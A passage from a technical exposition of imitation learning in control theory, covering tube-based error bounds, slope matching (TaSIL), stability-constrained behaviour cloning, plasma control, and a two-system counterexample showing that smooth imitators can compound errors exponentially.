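The proof is by induction on the steps. The deviation starts at zero. Suppose it has been at most $\varepsilon$ up to step $t$. Then every state so far lies in the tube, so every nudge so far was at most $\varepsilon/G$, and the stability inequality puts the next state within $G \cdot \varepsilon/G = \varepsilon$ of the expert's. The bounds on the nudges and the deviation depend on each other, but the argument isn't circular because the state at step $t+1$ depends only on nudges up to step $t$. The expert has to recover only from nudges of size $\varepsilon/G$ or less.

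### How far Lipschitz continuity goes

Suppose that both policies are $L$-Lipschitz and that $\|\Delta\|$ is at most $e_0$ on the expert's path. The nearest-demonstration bound from the first section then gives, at distance $d$ from the path,

$$\|\Delta\| \le e_0 + 2Ld.$$

The tube condition then reads $e_0 + 2L\varepsilon \le \varepsilon/G$. It has a solution only if $2LG < 1$, that is, if

$$\frac{2LC}{1-\rho} < 1,$$

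and the smallest tube that works has radius $\varepsilon = Ge_0/(1-2LG)$. For $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, $L$ must be below 0.05. At $L = 0.04$ and $e_0 = 0.001$ the deviation stays below 0.05 for a run of any length. At $L = 0.05$ there is no guarantee, however small $e_0$ is.

A limit of 0.05 means that moving the state by one unit changes the action by at most a twentieth of a unit. It is hard to steer with so little feedback. On the straight road, a driver who removes a fraction $k$ of the offset at each step has $L = k$ and $G = 1/k$, so $2LG = 2$ whatever $k$ is, and steering more gently does not bring the driver closer to meeting the condition.

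In general, the condition $2LC/(1-\rho) < 1$ implies that the system is stable in open loop, so the Lipschitz argument works only for systems that did not need the expert's feedback to be stable. To see why, suppose two runs of the system follow the same fixed sequence of actions, with no feedback. Compared with the expert's closed loop, each run has a disturbance equal to the fixed action minus the expert's action, and the two disturbances differ by at most $L$ times the gap between the runs. The stability inequality then gives a bound on the gap that grows or shrinks by a factor of $\rho + CL$ per step. Under the condition, this factor is below $(1+\rho)/2$, which is below 1, so the bound shrinks at every step.

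Pfrommer and colleagues find one case in which Lipschitz continuity is enough for any $L$. They let the gain be a curve instead of a number, so that nudges of size up to $s$ cause a deviation of at most $\gamma(s)$. Plain behaviour cloning suffices if $\gamma(s)$ shrinks faster than $s$, for instance like $10s^2$. With $L = 1$ and $e_0 = 0.001$, this curve gives a deviation of about 0.00001. But such systems are unusual, because small changes to the expert's action must have no first-order effect on the next state. After one step, the deviation is just the effect of the first nudge on the next state. If a small change in the action moves the next state in proportion, as steering does, $\gamma$ cannot shrink faster than $s$.

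### Matching the slope

The Lipschitz bound is loose because it allows for the worst pair of slopes, where the expert steers back at the full rate $L$ and the imitator steers away at the same rate. We can rule out this case if the imitator's derivative is close to the expert's on the path.

Let $e_1$ be the largest difference between the derivatives of the two policies on the expert's path, and let both policies be $M$-smooth. At distance $d$ from the path, the two tangents give actions that differ by at most $e_0 + e_1 d$. Each policy departs from its own tangent by at most $\tfrac{M}{2}d^2$. Together,

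$$\|\Delta\| \le e_0 + e_1 d + M d^2.$$

The constant $L$ has disappeared. Both policies may be steep, provided that they are steep in the same way.

Take $G = 10$, $e_0 = 0.001$, $e_1 = 0.02$ and $M = 1$. The tube condition is

$$0.001 + 0.02\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2 \le 0.1\,\varepsilon, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon^2 - 0.08\,\varepsilon + 0.001 \le 0.$$

It holds between the roots of the quadratic, about 0.0155 and 0.0645. By the induction above, the deviation stays below the smaller root at every step, however long the run lasts. Inside this tube no nudge exceeds 0.00155, so the expert needs to be stable only under disturbances up to that size.

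The argument no longer holds beyond the larger root, a deviation of 0.0645, because the curvature term $Md^2$ may then outweigh the expert's ability to recover. The range between the two roots leaves room for the imitator to start at a slightly different state from the expert. With $C = 1$, the same induction holds for a starting gap of up to 0.006, but with a wider tube of radius 0.04.

The previous section's system $f(x,u) = 1.9x + u$ with $\pi^*(x) = -x$ has this gain, and its expert has $L = 1$, twenty times the Lipschitz threshold. An imitator with $e_1 = 0.02$ has a slope between $-1.02$ and $-0.98$ at the resting point, so its closed loop multiplies small deviations from that point by at most 0.92. The argument fails once $e_1$ reaches $1/G = 0.1$. This limit is tight for this system, because an imitator with slope $-0.9$ has a multiplier of exactly 1 and offsets no longer shrink.

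The action error also has to be small enough for the quadratic to have a real root, which means $e_0 \le (1/G - e_1)^2/(4M)$. For $G = 10$ and $M = 1$:

| Derivative error $e_1$ | Largest action error $e_0$ with a guarantee | Deviation bound when $e_0 = 0.0005$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 0.0016 | 0.0068 |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.0138 |
| 0.08 | 0.0001 | none |

The requirements are much stricter for experts that recover slowly. With $\rho = 0.99$ the gain is 100, and the action error must be below 0.000025 even if the derivatives match perfectly. A tenfold increase in the gain makes the allowed action error a hundred times smaller. Once the conditions hold, though, the deviation is roughly proportional to the action error, at about $Ge_0/(1-Ge_1)$ when $e_0$ is small, and does not depend on the horizon.

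Pfrommer and colleagues also prove a simpler but looser version, in which the deviation is at most $8Ge_0$ if $e_1 \le 1/(4G)$ and $e_0 \le 1/(16G^2M)$. They also cover experts that recover badly from small disturbances. With a gain curve of $\sqrt{s}$, for example, a disturbance of 0.0001 may cause a deviation of 0.01. The tube condition is then $\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon^2$. Matching slopes leaves a remainder of $M\varepsilon^2$, which shrinks no faster than the allowed error, so the imitator has to match second derivatives too. In general, if the gain curve behaves like $s^{1/r}$, the imitator must match derivatives up to some order $p$ with $p + 1 > r$, so weaker experts require matching to a higher order.

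### Restricting the learner to stable policies

A year earlier, Tu and colleagues took a different approach, searching only among policies whose own closed loop is stable. The disturbance argument then works with the roles of expert and imitator exchanged. The expert's run is the imitator's closed loop with disturbance $\pi^* - \hat\pi$, which occurs at the expert's states, where it can be measured from the data. The argument uses no derivatives, but the learner has to know the dynamics well enough to tell which policies are stable.

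Their notion of stability, *incremental gain stability*, compares sums over whole runs and allows slower than exponential recovery. Its main parameter is an exponent $a \ge 1$. For deviations and disturbances below 1 and runs with the same start, the sum of the deviations, each raised to the power $a$, must be at most a constant times the sum of the disturbances. Exponentially stable systems have $a = 1$. For larger values they give the example

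$$x_{t+1} = \big(1 - \eta\,g(x_t)\big)\,x_t + \eta\,u_t, \qquad g(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{1+|x|^p},$$

which has $a = 1 + p$. With $\eta = 0.3$ and no input, the system removes 15 per cent of an offset of 1 in a single step, for any $p$. At an offset of 0.1 it removes 2.7 per cent if $p = 1$, and 0.0003 per cent if $p = 5$. Small errors are the ones that linger.

The main theorem concerns behaviour cloning with the stability constraint, for an expert that belongs to the policy class. To keep the summed action difference on the imitator's own run below $\varepsilon$, it suffices to have a number of demonstrations of order

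$$q\,H^{2a(1-1/a^2)}\,\varepsilon^{-2a},$$

where $q$ is the number of parameters in the policy. For $a = 1$ this is $q/\varepsilon^2$, with no dependence on the horizon. For $a = 2$ it grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^4$, so doubling the horizon takes eight times as many demonstrations, and halving the error takes sixteen times as many. Growth in $H$ is slower than linear as long as $a$ is below about 1.28.

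They also show why the constraint is needed. Consider a system whose first two components double at every step without control, and an expert that cancels the doubling and brings every state to zero in one step. Each of $n$ demonstrations starts displaced along the first component with probability $1 - 1/n$, and along the second with probability $1/n$. With probability at least $1/(2e)$, or about 18 per cent, the second kind of start never occurs in the data. A linear policy that controls the first component and ignores the second then fits the demonstrations perfectly. When a run starts along the second component, its state doubles at every step, and the expected error is at least $4(2^H - 1)/n$. With a thousand demonstrations and a horizon of 20, that is about 4,200. Smoothness does not help, since both policies are linear, with $L = 2$ and $M = 0$. The expert's derivative at any single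 state would have been enough to rule out the faulty policy, because it includes the response to the second component.

The constraint is hard to enforce in practice. The usual tool is an incremental Lyapunov function, a kind of distance between pairs of states that must shrink at every step, and the learner would have to verify that it does so throughout a region. Tu and colleagues leave the constraint out of their main implementation and rely on having enough data. In a study of linear systems, they found that enforcing the constraint made a small difference, and only when the expert was nearly unstable and data were scarce.

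Their other results suggest this is a little optimistic. They trained networks on 250 demonstrations of 100 steps each from a ten-dimensional version of the system above, with and without a soft penalty for violating stability. At $p = 1$, the median distance from the expert's final state was 0.34 for plain behaviour cloning and 0.15 with the penalty. At $p = 5$, the distances were 2.07 and 1.90. In the study of linear systems, where uncontrolled deviations could grow 3.6-fold per step, behaviour cloning without the constraint had a median final error of 504 after 200 demonstrations.

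A simulation of a four-legged robot, the Unitree Laikago, supported the qualitative prediction that more stable experts are easier to copy. The robot walked sideways for 1,000 steps under random pushes, and the expert was a controller that planned the forces on the feet. Faster walking made the expert's control loop less stable. More demonstrations reduced the error of behaviour cloning at 0.2 metres per second, but not at 0.3 or 0.4.

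Tu and colleagues also analysed an interactive method similar to DAgger, which starts from the expert's runs and gradually mixes in the learned policy. It clearly outperformed behaviour cloning in their experiments, but their bound for it is worse. They acknowledge this gap in the theory.

### Training on derivatives

TaSIL, short for Taylor Series Imitation Learning, drops the stability constraint and adds the derivatives to the training loss. For order $p$ the loss on one demonstration is

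$$\frac{1}{p+1}\sum_{j=0}^{p}\ \max_{t}\ \big\|\partial_x^{\,j}\Delta(x^*_t)\big\|,$$

where $\partial_x^{\,j}$ is the $j$-th derivative in the state. Order 0 is a form of behaviour cloning, and order 1 adds the slope. Every term refers to the expert's path, so training remains an ordinary supervised problem, and the theorem for the tube turns a small loss into a small deviation.

For a gain curve like $s^{1/r}$, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the deviation below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-r}/\delta$, up to logarithmic factors. With an ordinary linear gain, $r = 1$, so halving the deviation takes twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many to halve the error in the exponentially stable case of Tu and colleagues. The improvement comes from a sharper statistical tool, which shows that the learned policy's average loss falls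 as $1/n$, rather than the more general $1/\sqrt n$, when some policy in the class fits the expert exactly. The formula describes scaling and is unsuitable for deciding how many demonstrations to collect, because the proof only shows that one of the constants is below a million.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested how gain relates to the order of derivatives matched. They built a ten-dimensional system with gain curve $5s^\nu$, varied $\nu$ from 0.05 to 3, and trained on 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each. The theory predicts that matching actions alone stops working when $\nu$ falls to about 1, that matching slopes as well lowers this threshold to $1/2$, and that also matching second derivatives lowers it to $1/3$. Performance began to deteriorate around those values.

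The next experiments used walking bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with runs of 300 steps and expert networks trained by reinforcement learning. Adding the slope term improved behaviour cloning on all of the harder tasks, and brought it close to or above two methods that collect additional kinds of data: DAgger, and DART, which adds noise while the expert demonstrates so that the recordings contain recoveries. Plain behaviour cloning was already near the expert's level on an easy swimming task, where the expert recovers well from errors.

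The method worked there even though the theory does not strictly apply, which is encouraging. The learned policies used a smooth activation function, but the experts were ReLU networks, which have no finite $M$.

### Where the slope can come from

Matching derivatives requires data that demonstrations do not normally include. Software can compute the derivatives if the expert is a network, but a person with a joystick cannot report them. For the humanoid task, with 376 state components and 17 action components, the derivative at a single state has 6,392 entries. Zhang and colleagues describe both lines of work as having "exceedingly strong requirements", a way to certify stability in one case and access to the expert's derivatives in the other. Some newer work still needs derivatives. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) keeps the TaSIL loss and develops a version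 of it meant to stay safe when conditions change.

Pfrommer and colleagues partly address this by asking the expert for its action at a few states close to each recorded one and comparing the changes. In their tests with displacements of length 0.01, a single random displacement per state worked as well as the full derivative for bodies with 17 state components. The larger bodies, with 111 and 376 components, benefited from more displacements, up to the 50 they tried. The expert must still be able to supply actions at states it did not visit.

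However, the same calculation shows that ordinary recordings can be enough if they are spread out. Consider one state component, and suppose that $|\Delta|$ is at most $e$ throughout an interval reaching a distance $s$ to each side of a state on the path. By Taylor's formula, the derivative error at that state satisfies

$$e_1 \le \frac{e}{s} + Ms.$$

With $M = 1$, $s = 0.01$ and $e = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.02, the value in the worked case. So data that cover a centimetre on either side of the path determine the slope well enough if the action error there is 0.0001, a tenth of what the worked case allowed on the path. If all the data lie on the path, as with the car whose demonstrations never leave the centre of the lane, $s$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

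Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple behaviour cloning has low execution error with limited compounding if the expert is smooth and stabilises the system, and the distribution of its runs has a sufficiently spread-out density. The result requires neither derivatives nor a stability constraint, and it holds even if the system is unstable in open loop. When the expert's natural runs lack that spread, Zhang and colleagues create it by adding noise during the demonstrations.

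### The linear case, and a plasma

For linear policies, the connection between spread and slope is exact. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) derives it for a linear system with an expert $\pi^*(x) = K^*x + b^*$ and an imitator $\hat\pi(x) = \hat Kx + \hat b$. The slopes of the two policies are the matrices $K^*$ and $\hat K$, which engineers call gains, in a different sense from the loop's gain $G$.

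With one state component, the action difference at state $x$ is $(\hat K - K^*)x + (\hat b - b^*)$. Its mean square over the data is at least its variance, which is $(\hat K - K^*)^2$ times the variance of $x$. If the mean square action error is $e^2$, the slope error is therefore at most $e$ divided by the standard deviation of the recorded states. With several components, the least varied direction sets the limit:

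$$\|\hat K - K^*\| \le \frac{e}{\sqrt{\lambda_0}},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the variance of the expert's states in every direction. A training error of 0.001 with a standard deviation of at least 0.05 in every direction gives a slope error of at most 0.02. If one direction varies by only 0.005, the bound rises to 0.2, which is too much for an expert with $G = 10$.

Xia and colleagues show that if the training error is small enough, the learned loop is stable too. The state then settles exponentially towards the expert's resting point, to within a mean square error proportional to that of training. Their constants do not depend on the length of the run once $\lambda_0$ is fixed. That condition needs care, because in a system without noise a stabilising expert soon comes to rest, and the remainder of a long recording consists of near copies of the resting state. The variance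 averaged over the recording then falls roughly in inverse proportion to its length. Many short recordings from varied starting points therefore improve $\lambda_0$ more than a few long ones.

The paper contrasts the linear result with its main subject, plasma control, where imitation errors can do much more harm. A plasma consists of charged particles that move in an electric field they create themselves, and in fusion devices small ripples in the plasma can grow quickly. The expert applies an external field that exactly cancels the plasma's own. In the paper's example, the expert's runs contain a ripple of only one wavelength, which the imitator cancels perfectly. At half that wavelength, the imitator applies a tiny constant push that does not respond to the plasma's state. Its training error equals the size of this push, so it can be arbitrarily small. But any ripple at the shorter wavelength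 grows at a rate of about 0.257 per unit of time, doubling every 2.7 units and growing by a factor of a million in about 54.

The imitator again lacks the expert's slope. The expert responds to the shorter ripple at full strength and the imitator does not respond at all, but the difference does not show in the recordings because they contain no such ripple. Matching the slope might not be enough to restore the guarantee here, however. Under the expert, the electric field decays exponentially, but the mean-square distance between two particle distributions stays constant as the particles stream freely. The expert's loop therefore has no $\rho$ below 1 in that distance, and the disturbance argument does not apply.

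In simulations of a similar plasma, Xia and colleagues trained one policy by behaviour cloning on 400 expert runs and another on 1,200. Both eventually let the electric energy grow, though the second did so later. They trained a third policy by starting from the first and adding 800 runs through a single round of DAgger, for the same total of 1,200. This third policy stayed much closer to the expert over long runs.

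## Two stable systems that no single smooth policy can imitate

The plasma in the previous section was a difficult case because the expert's control did not make every disturbance fade. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can be unsafe even when the system is stable both by itself (in open loop) and under the expert, and all the functions involved are smooth. Their counterexample uses two such systems, whose experts produce identical demonstrations. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrations destabilises at least one of the systems.

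### What the theorem states

Theorem 1 concerns *simple* policies, which choose an action using only the current state, not the time or past states. A simple policy's average action is $L$-Lipschitz and $M$-smooth in the state, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. A network with smooth activation functions qualifies, with or without Gaussian noise of a fixed size added to its output.

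Let $k \ge 1$ and $s \ge 2$ be whole numbers, and let $\epsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$. Up to a constant, $n$ exact samples determine an unknown function of $k$ inputs with $s$ bounded derivatives to within this error. For each $k$ and $s$, there is a family of imitation problems with $k+2$ state components. Every $f$ and every $\pi^*$ in the family is deterministic, Lipschitz and smooth, with constants below fixed bounds. Each $f$ is incrementally stable both in open loop and with its $\pi^*$, with the same $C$ and $\rho$ throughout. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations but does not know which member of the family they come from.

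Some algorithm then achieves, on every problem in the family,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{expert-distribution error}] \le c_1\,\epsilon_n.$$

But for every algorithm that returns simple policies, the family contains a problem on which

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{execution error}] \ge c_2\,\min\left\{1.05^H\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $k$ and $s$. Learning to copy the expert well on the expert's own states is an ordinary, solvable problem, but the execution error can still be exponentially larger than the error on those states.

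More data helps, but slowly. A hundred extra steps multiply $1.05^H$ by about 131. To offset this, the number of demonstrations must grow 11-fold if $k=1$ and $s=2$, and about 17,000-fold if $k=4$ and $s=2$. The term $1/(ML^2)$ caps the theorem's lower bound on error. This cap is a thousand times lower when $L = M = 10$ than when $L = M = 1$, so the theorem gives a weaker bound for policies that are steep or bend sharply.

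Theorem 2 rules out the possibility that the imitator's average cost is large only because of a few rare disasters. With at least some fixed probability, the imitator incurs a cost that satisfies the same bound with different constants, while the expert's cost is exactly zero.

Neither statement depends on how the algorithm learns its policy. Both apply to behaviour cloning, methods that infer a cost function from the demonstrations, and offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data, as long as the method never interacts with the system. Knowing the cost function or the distribution of starting states does not help, and neither do longer demonstrations, even infinitely long ones. The systems are also easy to steer, since a single action of moderate size can take any state to any other.

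### Identical demonstrations from different systems

The core of the proof is a pair of linear systems $x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + u_t$ with linear experts $u_t = K_i x_t$. Simchowitz and colleagues define the pair for any strength $\mu$ between 0 and 0.5. At $\mu = 0.4$ the matrices are

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1.4 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K_1 = \begin{bmatrix} -1.4 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

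$$A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} -0.9 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & -0.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Write the state as $(y, z)$. Adding the matrices gives the closed loops, and they coincide:

$$A_1 + K_1 = A_2 + K_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each expert sets $y$ to zero in one step and shrinks $z$ by 80 per cent per step, so both loops are stable with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$.

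Both systems are also stable without control. A linear system is stable if all the eigenvalues of its matrix are below 1 in absolute value. Those of $A_2$ are $-0.9$ and $0.2$, and those of $A_1$ are both $0.8$. System 1 is slow to settle, though. From the state $(1, 0)$, with no action, $y$ rises to 1.4, 1.6 and 1.66 in the first three steps, then falls to 0.91 by step 10 and 0.18 by step 20. It falls because a positive $y$ makes $z$ negative, through the entry $-0.6$, and a negative $z$ then pulls $y$ down, through the entry $0.6$.

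Suppose every demonstration starts with $y = 0$. At a state $(0, z)$, both experts choose the action $(-0.6z,\ 0)$, and both systems move to $(0,\ 0.2z)$. For example, a run from $(0, 1)$ passes through $(0, 0.2)$ and $(0, 0.04)$ on either system, with the same actions. Because $y$ stays at zero, a learner cannot distinguish the two systems from any number of such runs.

A linear imitator that matches these demonstrations must have the experts' second column. Its first column, the response to $y$, is free:

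$$\hat K = \begin{bmatrix} a & -0.6 \\ b & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The entry $-0.6$ exactly cancels the pull of $z$ on $y$, and that pull was what kept system 1 stable. Expert 1 can afford to cancel it because it also corrects $y$ directly, with the entry $-1.4$, but the direct correction never appears in the recordings. Under the imitator, $y$ evolves by itself:

$$y_{t+1} = (1.4 + a)\,y_t \ \text{ on system 1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = (a - 0.9)\,y_t \ \text{ on system 2}.$$

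System 1 is stable only if $a$ lies between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, and system 2 only if $a$ lies between $-0.1$ and $1.9$, so no value of $a$ makes both stable.

| Imitator's slope $a$ | Growth of $y$ per step, system 1 | Growth of $y$ per step, system 2 | Steps for 0.001 to exceed 1 on the worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (as expert 1) | 0 | 2.3 | 9 |
| −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 27 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 50 |
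| 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 21 |
| 0.9 (as expert 2) | 2.3 | 0 | 9 |

Even with the best compromise, $a = -0.25$, both systems amplify an error in $y$ by 15 per cent per step, so an error of 0.001 grows to 1.08 after 50 steps. In general, the smallest achievable growth rate is $1 + \tfrac38\mu$, slightly above the $1 + \tfrac14\mu$ in the published proof.

Each expert's policy is sensible in its own system but among the worst choices in the other.

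In the previous section, an expert with gain $G$ tolerated an error of less than $1/G$ in the imitator's derivative. Here $G = 1.25$, so the limit is 0.8. But the two experts' responses to $y$ differ by 2.3 in the first entry alone, so every imitator differs from at least one of them by at least 1.15. Querying the expert at a single state off the recorded path would remove the ambiguity. At $(0.01,\ 0)$, expert 1 would choose $(-0.014,\ 0.006)$ and expert 2 would choose $(0.009,\ 0)$.

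### Stability at the cost of imitation

Control theorists have long studied when one controller can stabilise two different systems. Doing nothing stabilises both systems in this pair, but the policy must also imitate the demonstrations. At $(0, 1)$ the experts' action is $-0.6$ and the do-nothing policy's is 0, which is a large imitation error.

There are milder compromises. Take

$$\hat K = \begin{bmatrix} -0.2 & -0.4 \\ -1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

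Adding it to $A_1$ gives eigenvalues of size 0.75, and adding it to $A_2$ gives a largest eigenvalue of size 0.92, so this policy stabilises both systems. It does this by leaving part of the effect of $z$ on $y$ in place and strengthening the response of $z$ to $y$, but it has an action error of $0.2$ per unit of $z$ on the demonstrated states.

The same trade-off explains the ceiling $1/(ML^2)$. A detour through $z$ can stabilise the system only if the link from $y$ to $z$ times the link back is at least about 0.14 in magnitude. A policy with a large Lipschitz constant $L$ can make the first link about as strong as $L$, so the link back, which is its slope error on the demonstrated states, need only be of order $1/L$. If the policy is also $M$-smooth, it can have this wrong slope at the origin and return to the right one over a distance of order $1/(ML)$. The resulting action error is the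 slope error times this distance, or of order $1/(ML^2)$. An imitator with an error of that size can avoid the exponential growth.

### Where the first error comes from

Nothing has gone wrong so far because nothing has pushed $y$ away from zero. An algorithm can also copy a noiseless linear expert exactly after a few demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a nonlinear problem that the imitator must solve in its first step and can solve only approximately.

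They add $k$ further components to the state and place a second region some distance from the origin. Half of the runs start there. In that region the expert's action is $g(x)$ in the direction of $y$, where $g$ is an unknown curved function, and the dynamics subtract $g(x)$ again. The expert lands exactly on the origin and stays there. An imitator that has learned an approximation $\hat g$ lands at

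$$y = \hat g(x) - g(x),$$

so its estimation error turns into a displacement in the one direction that the demonstrations never explore. From then on the linear pair takes over and amplifies it. Each of these demonstrations contains one informative action followed by zeros, which is why recording for longer adds nothing.

The other half of the runs start close to the origin with $y = 0$ and the remaining components spread out. They show the imitator how the expert responds to $z$. Smooth transition functions, equal to 1 inside a ball and 0 outside a larger one, join the regions, and the nonlinear terms are small enough to preserve stability.

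### From matrices to smooth policies

The proof uses smoothness to extend the argument from matrices to trained networks, and here smoothness hurts the imitator. If an $M$-smooth policy has small errors on the states spread around the origin, its slope in those directions must be close to the expert's, for the same reason that spread-out data determined the slope in the previous section. So near the origin the policy behaves like one of the matrices $\hat K$ above, whatever its response to $y$, and with one of the two systems it makes the state grow. Since the policy departs from its tangent only quadratically, the growth continues until the state is some distance from the origin.

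The argument so far does not rule out an imitator that happens to land on a resting point of the unstable loop. For example, the loop $y_{t+1} = 1.15\,y_t - 0.00015$ stays at 0.001 forever if it starts there. To exclude this case, the construction multiplies the landing error by either $1+\tau$ or $1-\tau$, where $\tau$ is a small fixed number and the sign is again unknown. With $\tau = 0.1$, the imitator starts at 0.0011 or 0.0009, and the difference between these two runs grows by 15 per cent per step, so they cannot both stay near the origin.

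If the noise has the same distribution in every state, comparing two runs also removes its effect, because we can give both runs the same random draws and the noise cancels out of the gap between them. This cancellation fails when the noise depends on the state.

The full proof uses $\mu = 0.25$ and gets growth of $17/16$, or 1.0625, per step. Theorem 1 gives the rounder, weaker figure of 1.05.

### Training networks on the construction

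Simchowitz and colleagues also used the construction as a benchmark. They used system 1 with four state components and reduced $\mu$ to 0.125 so that the growth would remain visible over longer runs. At that value, an imitator that copies the response to $z$ and ignores $y$ amplifies an error in $y$ by 12.5 per cent per step, or 43-fold over 32 steps. The unknown function $g$ was a small random network, and the imitators were small networks trained for 10,000 iterations on 8,192 demonstrations. They scored each imitator by its largest deviation in $y$, which the expert keeps at zero, over runs of up to 32 steps. They trained each method with five seeds and ran it from 16 starting states for each seed.

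Plain behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss did badly. Over a single training run, the error on held-out demonstrations went down while the deviation during execution went up, so the checkpoint with the best validation score was one of the worst policies.

Purely random actions and no action at all both beat every learned policy on the longer runs. Both gave larger deviations at first, but these did not accumulate, because the system is stable when left alone. The comparison favours them, since the score ignores whether the actions resemble the expert's, but it does show that deviations accumulate because of feedback through the learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues cite a similar empirical finding by Block and colleagues (2023), that instability in behaviour cloning arises more from the loop between the system and an imperfect policy than from the system itself.

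Some more elaborate methods, including diffusion policy and replica noising, did better than plain behaviour cloning. Diffusion policy trains a network to turn random noise into samples from a distribution of actions, and replica noising is a form of data augmentation. Diffusion policies that executed action chunks of four or eight steps did better still, and their error did not grow exponentially. The policy does not react to the state during a chunk, which removes the harmful feedback and lets the system's own stability reduce errors.

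The advantage of diffusion is more surprising. Such models are usually recommended because human demonstrators solve a task in several different ways, but the expert here is deterministic and solves it in only one. In the published abstract, Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for these complex policies "preliminary", which seems right, since they tested small networks on a single benchmark that they designed to be hard.

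### Three ways to handle an unknown sign

The simulations suggest that the theorem's restriction to simple policies matters, and a one-dimensional version of the problem makes it clear why. Let the imitator use the compromise slope $a = -0.25$ and add a further correction $u$. Then $y$ follows

$$y_{t+1} = \xi\, r\, y_t + u_t, \qquad r = 1.15,$$

where $\xi = +1$ for system 1 and $\xi = -1$ for system 2. The imitator knows $r$ but not the sign $\xi$. A linear correction $u = my$ gives growth of $|m + r|$ or $|m - r|$ per step, and the larger of these is $r + |m|$. So no choice of $m$ does better than zero, and the growth stays at 1.15. A smooth policy is nearly linear close to the origin and has the same problem.

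Suppose the policy alternates over time, playing $u = -ry$ at odd steps and $u = +ry$ at even steps. If $\xi = +1$, the first action cancels $y$. If $\xi = -1$, the first action turns $y$ from 0.001 into $-0.0023$, and the second cancels it. Either way, $y$ reaches zero within two steps and stays there. Both rules are linear, so they are as smooth as a policy can be, but the policy needs a clock to alternate between them. It could instead use memory, computing $\xi r$ after one step as $(y_2 - u_1)/y_1$ and cancelling $y$ from then on. This version works even if $r$ is unknown, and engineers would recognise it as adaptive control.

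**Randomness that depends on the state.** Let the policy toss a coin at each step and play $+ry$ or $-ry$. With probability one half it guesses correctly and $y$ becomes zero for good. Otherwise $y$ grows by a factor of 2.3. Simchowitz and colleagues call this a benevolent gambler's ruin, after the gambler who doubles the stake until everything is gone, except that here losing everything is the aim. From 0.001, the deviation exceeds 1 only after nine wrong guesses in a row, which has probability $1/512$. If the cost of a deviation cannot exceed 1, its expected value at step $t$ is

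$$2^{-t}\min\{1,\ 2.3^t \times 0.001\},$$

which never rises above about 0.0031. The average action is zero in every state, so it is perfectly smooth. However, the spread of the actions is proportional to $|y|$, and the definition of a simple policy forbids that.

**A non-smooth rule.** The policy can also base its guess on the distance of $y$ from zero. It divides the distances into rings, each reaching 5.29 ($= 2.3^2$) times as far out as the one inside it, and plays $+ry$ and $-ry$ in alternate rings. A wrong guess multiplies the distance by 2.3, so after at most two wrong guesses $y$ enters a ring with the opposite rule, which cancels the deviation on the next step. The deviation never grows more than 5.29-fold and is gone within three steps. This policy is deterministic and uses no clock or memory, but it switches infinitely often as $y$ approaches zero.

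All three tricks also work in the full construction behind Theorem 1. Simchowitz and colleagues sketch a proof that alternating policies, and policies that execute chunks of three actions, keep the execution error proportional to the estimation error of $g$, with no exponential factor. For the rings, they need a bound on steepness ($L$) but none on bending ($M$). The imitator therefore fails on this construction because of the limit on bending together with the other restrictions. A limit on steepness alone would not make it fail.

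Training would not reveal any of this. Allowing policies outside the simple class does not lower the best achievable error on the expert's own state distribution, so a developer who compared the two kinds of policy by validation loss would have no reason to prefer the kind that works.

### Random policies in general, and unstable systems

Theorem 3 asks how much randomness can help on the same family of problems. It keeps the smooth average action but lets the noise vary with the state, which admits Gaussian policies of varying spread and mixtures of a few distinct actions. A mild technical condition excludes policies that hide abrupt behaviour behind very rare, very large actions. With enough demonstrations, the execution error is then at least a constant times

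$$\min\left\{1.05^H\epsilon_n,\ \epsilon_n^{\,1-q}\right\}$$

for some $q$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the technical condition. The exponential growth may now stop much earlier, but the execution error still shrinks more slowly than the expert-distribution error.

The coin-tossing policy behaves this way. Its worst expected cost scales as the initial error to the power $\ln 2/\ln 2.3 \approx 0.83$, so reducing the initial error 1,000-fold reduces the cost only about 300-fold. The theorem measures execution error by a root mean square, which gives extra weight to rare large deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues suspect that the same bound holds for the ordinary average.

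If the system is unstable in open loop, no type of policy helps. Theorem 4 gives a family of smooth problems in which the expert stabilises the system perfectly, and for every algorithm some problem has

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{execution error}] \ge c\,\min\{2^H\epsilon_n,\ 1\}.$$

The policy may be random, non-smooth and dependent on the entire history. The bound holds for horizons up to $\tfrac12 e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the number of state components, so 43 components are enough for a horizon of 100 steps.

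The proof replaces the unknown sign with an unknown rotation. At each step, the system rotates the state in a way only the expert knows and stretches it by a factor above 1. The expert's action cancels the result exactly, so the demonstrations stay at a resting point and contain no information about the rotations. An imitator with a small error has to guess which direction its state will point next. In one dimension it can try both directions, but in 100 dimensions a blind guess typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with the right direction. Even the best action along the guessed direction then shortens the state by only half a per cent. Remembering earlier steps doesn't help either, because every step has a new rotation.

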